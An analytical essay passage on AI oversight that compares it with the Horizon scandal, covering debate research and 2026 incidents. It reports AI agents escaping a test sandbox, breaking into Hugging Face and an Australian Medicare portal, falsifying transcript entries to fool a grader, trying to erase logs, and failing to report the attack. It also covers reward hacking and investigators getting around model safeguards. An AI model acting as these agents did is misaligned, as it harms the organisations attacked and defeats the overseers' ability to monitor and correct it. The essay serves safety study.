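Debate may also help during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is about models that learn to earn high scores from an AI judge without doing the task properly. Using a weaker judge lowered accuracy, but letting the first debater reply to its critic raised it almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. In preliminary experiments, adding the reply did not improve accuracy with the normal judge.

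*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when a critic helps a judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of the five model pairings tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic had said. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

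*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found an advantage for sincere debaters. All of the judges were AI models, so the result may not apply to people. Even if it does, the advantage favours the truth only when the debater's belief is correct. An AI that had learned from the Post Office's case files could have argued sincerely for a conviction.

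Debate between AIs would have helped Horizon's victims least in their criminal trials, where they most needed help. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier studies debate outperformed a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In the criminal trials, the defence couldn't see Fujitsu's error log, so an AI arguing for a subpostmaster would have had no more evidence than her barrister. By the High Court case, both sides' experts had the records and could narrow their disagreements. AI debaters might have done this in days, but only after the Post Office and Fujitsu had handed over the records.

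## How quickly misconduct by AI agents was found in 2026

The experiments with planted faults measured what investigators can find when they know there may be a fault. In 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations, and the companies running the agents had to find faults that nobody had planted. These incidents are the closest thing to direct evidence of how long it takes to correct software that acts on its own.

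### Four incidents and their dates

The largest incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they got online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, mostly to look for ways to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

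Three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the site blocked its request for some information. This happened before dawn on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

Less is public about the other two cases. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Ukrainian news site bzh.life mentions that Google's Gemini reached the systems of three companies during a security test in May (*ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*).

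| Incident | Act | Noticed | Traced to the developer's AI | Disclosed | Repair | Time from act to noticing | Time from act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, by the victim | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face closed the entry points and replaced credentials; OpenAI stopped the test and withdrew the model | 2 days at most | 5 days; 10 days |
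| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by the developer | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency; 24 September to the public | A minister asked for the data to move to a newer site | 54 days at most | 83 days; 97 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | No clear account | 4 months at most | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Gemini test | May | By September | By September | By September | No clear account | About 4 months at most | About 4 months at most |

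In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff began stopping the test on 19 July, eight days after the first break-in, according to the company's technical report. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. Correction therefore took between 8 and 18 days, depending on what counts as repair, so this case alone rules out a lower bound measured in years.

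OpenAI doesn't deserve all the credit for that speed. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended on 12 July for reasons that METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI started to act.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's agents had been misusing the same piece of shared software since the spring. Its staff saw signs of this on three occasions before the break-in:

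- On 26 May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the shared software had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July.

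By 27 June OpenAI had completed the first two stages of correction. People had noticed the activity and attributed it to the agents, but they had not accepted that it was serious enough to stop. Most of the delay in the Horizon case came at the same stage, where it lasted years.

Information held by one team also failed to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI admits in its report that, as late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or did not see why it mattered. Similarly, the knowledge in Fujitsu's tickets had stayed with the engineers. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios interprets the report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

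The software rebuilt on 5 and 6 July came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again less than two days later, just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI had trained some of these agents during the weeks when the first message board was in use, and when they could no longer use the old method, they devised another. Horizon's software never devised a way around a fix. The agents still don't perfectly fit the definition of an adversarial fault, since they were trying to get past an obstacle to their task and showed little interest in the investigators who had put it there.

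As with Horizon, the time to correction depends on which fault one measures. The break-in at Hugging Face took 8 to 18 days to correct. OpenAI's staff knew of the agents' unauthorised internet access about eight weeks before they stopped the test. The models' tendency to ignore limits when a task is hard may take much longer to correct. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that this 22 per cent accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks would eliminate much of what prompts the behaviour, but training had also rewarded some models for similar shortcuts. METR estimates that a full investigation, including a search for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

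OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company is judging the system against an incident whose details it already knows. Under another new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule may matter more than the extended monitoring, because an alert had reached people on 27 June and they let the test continue.

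### How two companies traced the attack

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed it to a system of autonomous AI agents but could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters timeline in which the companies did not communicate until about 20 July, perhaps because the timeline omits this first contact.

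OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face because they kept misbehaving. The alert on 19 July came from their separate activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. While following it up, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

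Each company had held part of the answer for days, and they found the source within a day of comparing what they had. The subpostmasters' cases also became much easier to attribute to Horizon once people compared them, but that did not happen until 2009. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received the alert of 19 July and might have taken much longer to suspect its own models. Hugging Face, which had the server's name, could still have found the source by itself. The act that triggered the alert added to the chance of discovery, as each further act does in the earlier model of concealment.

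OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it linked the breach there to one of its own models, and told the public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was among the first reports.

Sometimes a person stops an agent before it does any damage. In July, during test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents used false identities to try to persuade a human software maintainer to accept malicious code, but he rejected it. He could do this because the code needed his approval, whereas subpostmasters had no power to reject a false shortfall.

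### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The Medicare case took far longer, even though the agent does not seem to have tried to hide. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November. It divides into three parts:

OpenAI took 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to tell the agency, and the government took 14 more to tell the public, for a total of 97 days.

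The first part was a delay in noticing the incident. OpenAI found it by going back over billions of test and training runs, in a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. The response to a conspicuous incident thus uncovered a less visible one, much as the Volkswagen scandal led European governments to test other companies' diesels.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the break-in from OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government would examine why its own systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

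OpenAI then took 29 days to disclose what it already knew its agent had done. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations. He called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

Finding the right person to tell took up some of the last 14 days. OpenAI had written to an address for security tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. They began checking the claim after the weekend. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the notification reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September. The released documents show that the notification took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

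OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day but took a month to tell Services Australia. One likely reason is that Hugging Face already knew that somebody had attacked it and had said so publicly, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting, whereas Services Australia knew nothing. The Medicare breach was also much less serious. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI was also working through a long list, and has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

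Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. Such a law could shorten the 29 days between detection and reporting, but not the 54 days before detection.

### Investigators who used AI

Hugging Face gives AI much of the credit for its quick response. Language models sorted through its security alerts and helped flag the break-in. AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company says took hours instead of the usual days.

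But AI safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could download and run on its own computers. It said that it was not arguing against safeguards, and advised others to have such a model ready before they need one. A small business without suitable computers or specialist staff would find that hard.

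METR's investigators ran into similar filters, but OpenAI turned them off for the investigation. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read them. METR says people could not have done this work in the time available.

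METR's AI analysts were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not realise for some time. Another examined an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but its summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a third to check the case, it suggested that the behaviour was less worrying than it looked because other agents had approved it.

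Sol was also an awkward choice of investigator because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been running on it. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove confidential information from the published account, although METR says that it disclosed any important omissions.

### What the agents tried to hide

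The attack is also evidence from outside the laboratory that agents try to alter the record of what they have done. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples it found were small, obvious trials of the technique. Some agents also wanted to erase earlier parts of their transcripts, but METR found no sign that they had managed it by 13 July.

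OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave METR, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. The disagreement matters because the other findings about the incident also depend on these records.

The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated grader that they thought would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI ran no such check. They often planned how to get past automated security systems, but METR found only rare and weak signs of plans to avoid detection by people. The agents usually stated their intentions plainly in their chains of thought, which made the investigation much easier.

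None of the agents reported the attack. METR's search found between three and six that had considered alerting a human to misconduct but did not. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone, though an agent on a helpline would have somebody to tell. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but their failure to report it counts against relying on AI systems to report faults.

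### Slow cases that have yet to appear

The lags in the table are short partly because misconduct that began and came to light in 2026 can't have gone unnoticed for more than a year, even if such misconduct usually goes unnoticed for longer.

The earlier model of discovery shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that people discover a certain kind of misconduct at a rate of 0.10 a year, so that it lasts ten years on average. If 100 cases began in the middle of 2026, the share discovered by the end of the year would be

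1 − e^(−0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.049,

or about five cases. Those five would have lasted three months on average. If the rate were ten times as high, people would discover about 39 of the 100 cases by the end of the year, and these would also have lasted about three months on average. Someone who saw only the discovered cases could not tell from their lags whether such misconduct typically lasted one year or ten.

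Few of these agents had any reason to stay hidden for long, either. Each was working on one task and would finish its run within days, whether or not anyone read the transcript in August. METR describes their efforts to evade security as fairly short-sighted, aimed at whatever was blocking the next step. Human spies, who want to keep their access, go undetected far longer than the typical intruder. An AI trying to keep its access for years would presumably act less often than the agents that set off OpenAI's alert on 19 July.

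The developers also had far better records than the subpostmasters did. OpenAI could search what its agents had done and, in many cases, what they had written while deciding to do it. In the week before the Australian hearing, the company said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Services Australia could see only its own side of the exchange with the agent and did not notice anything wrong.
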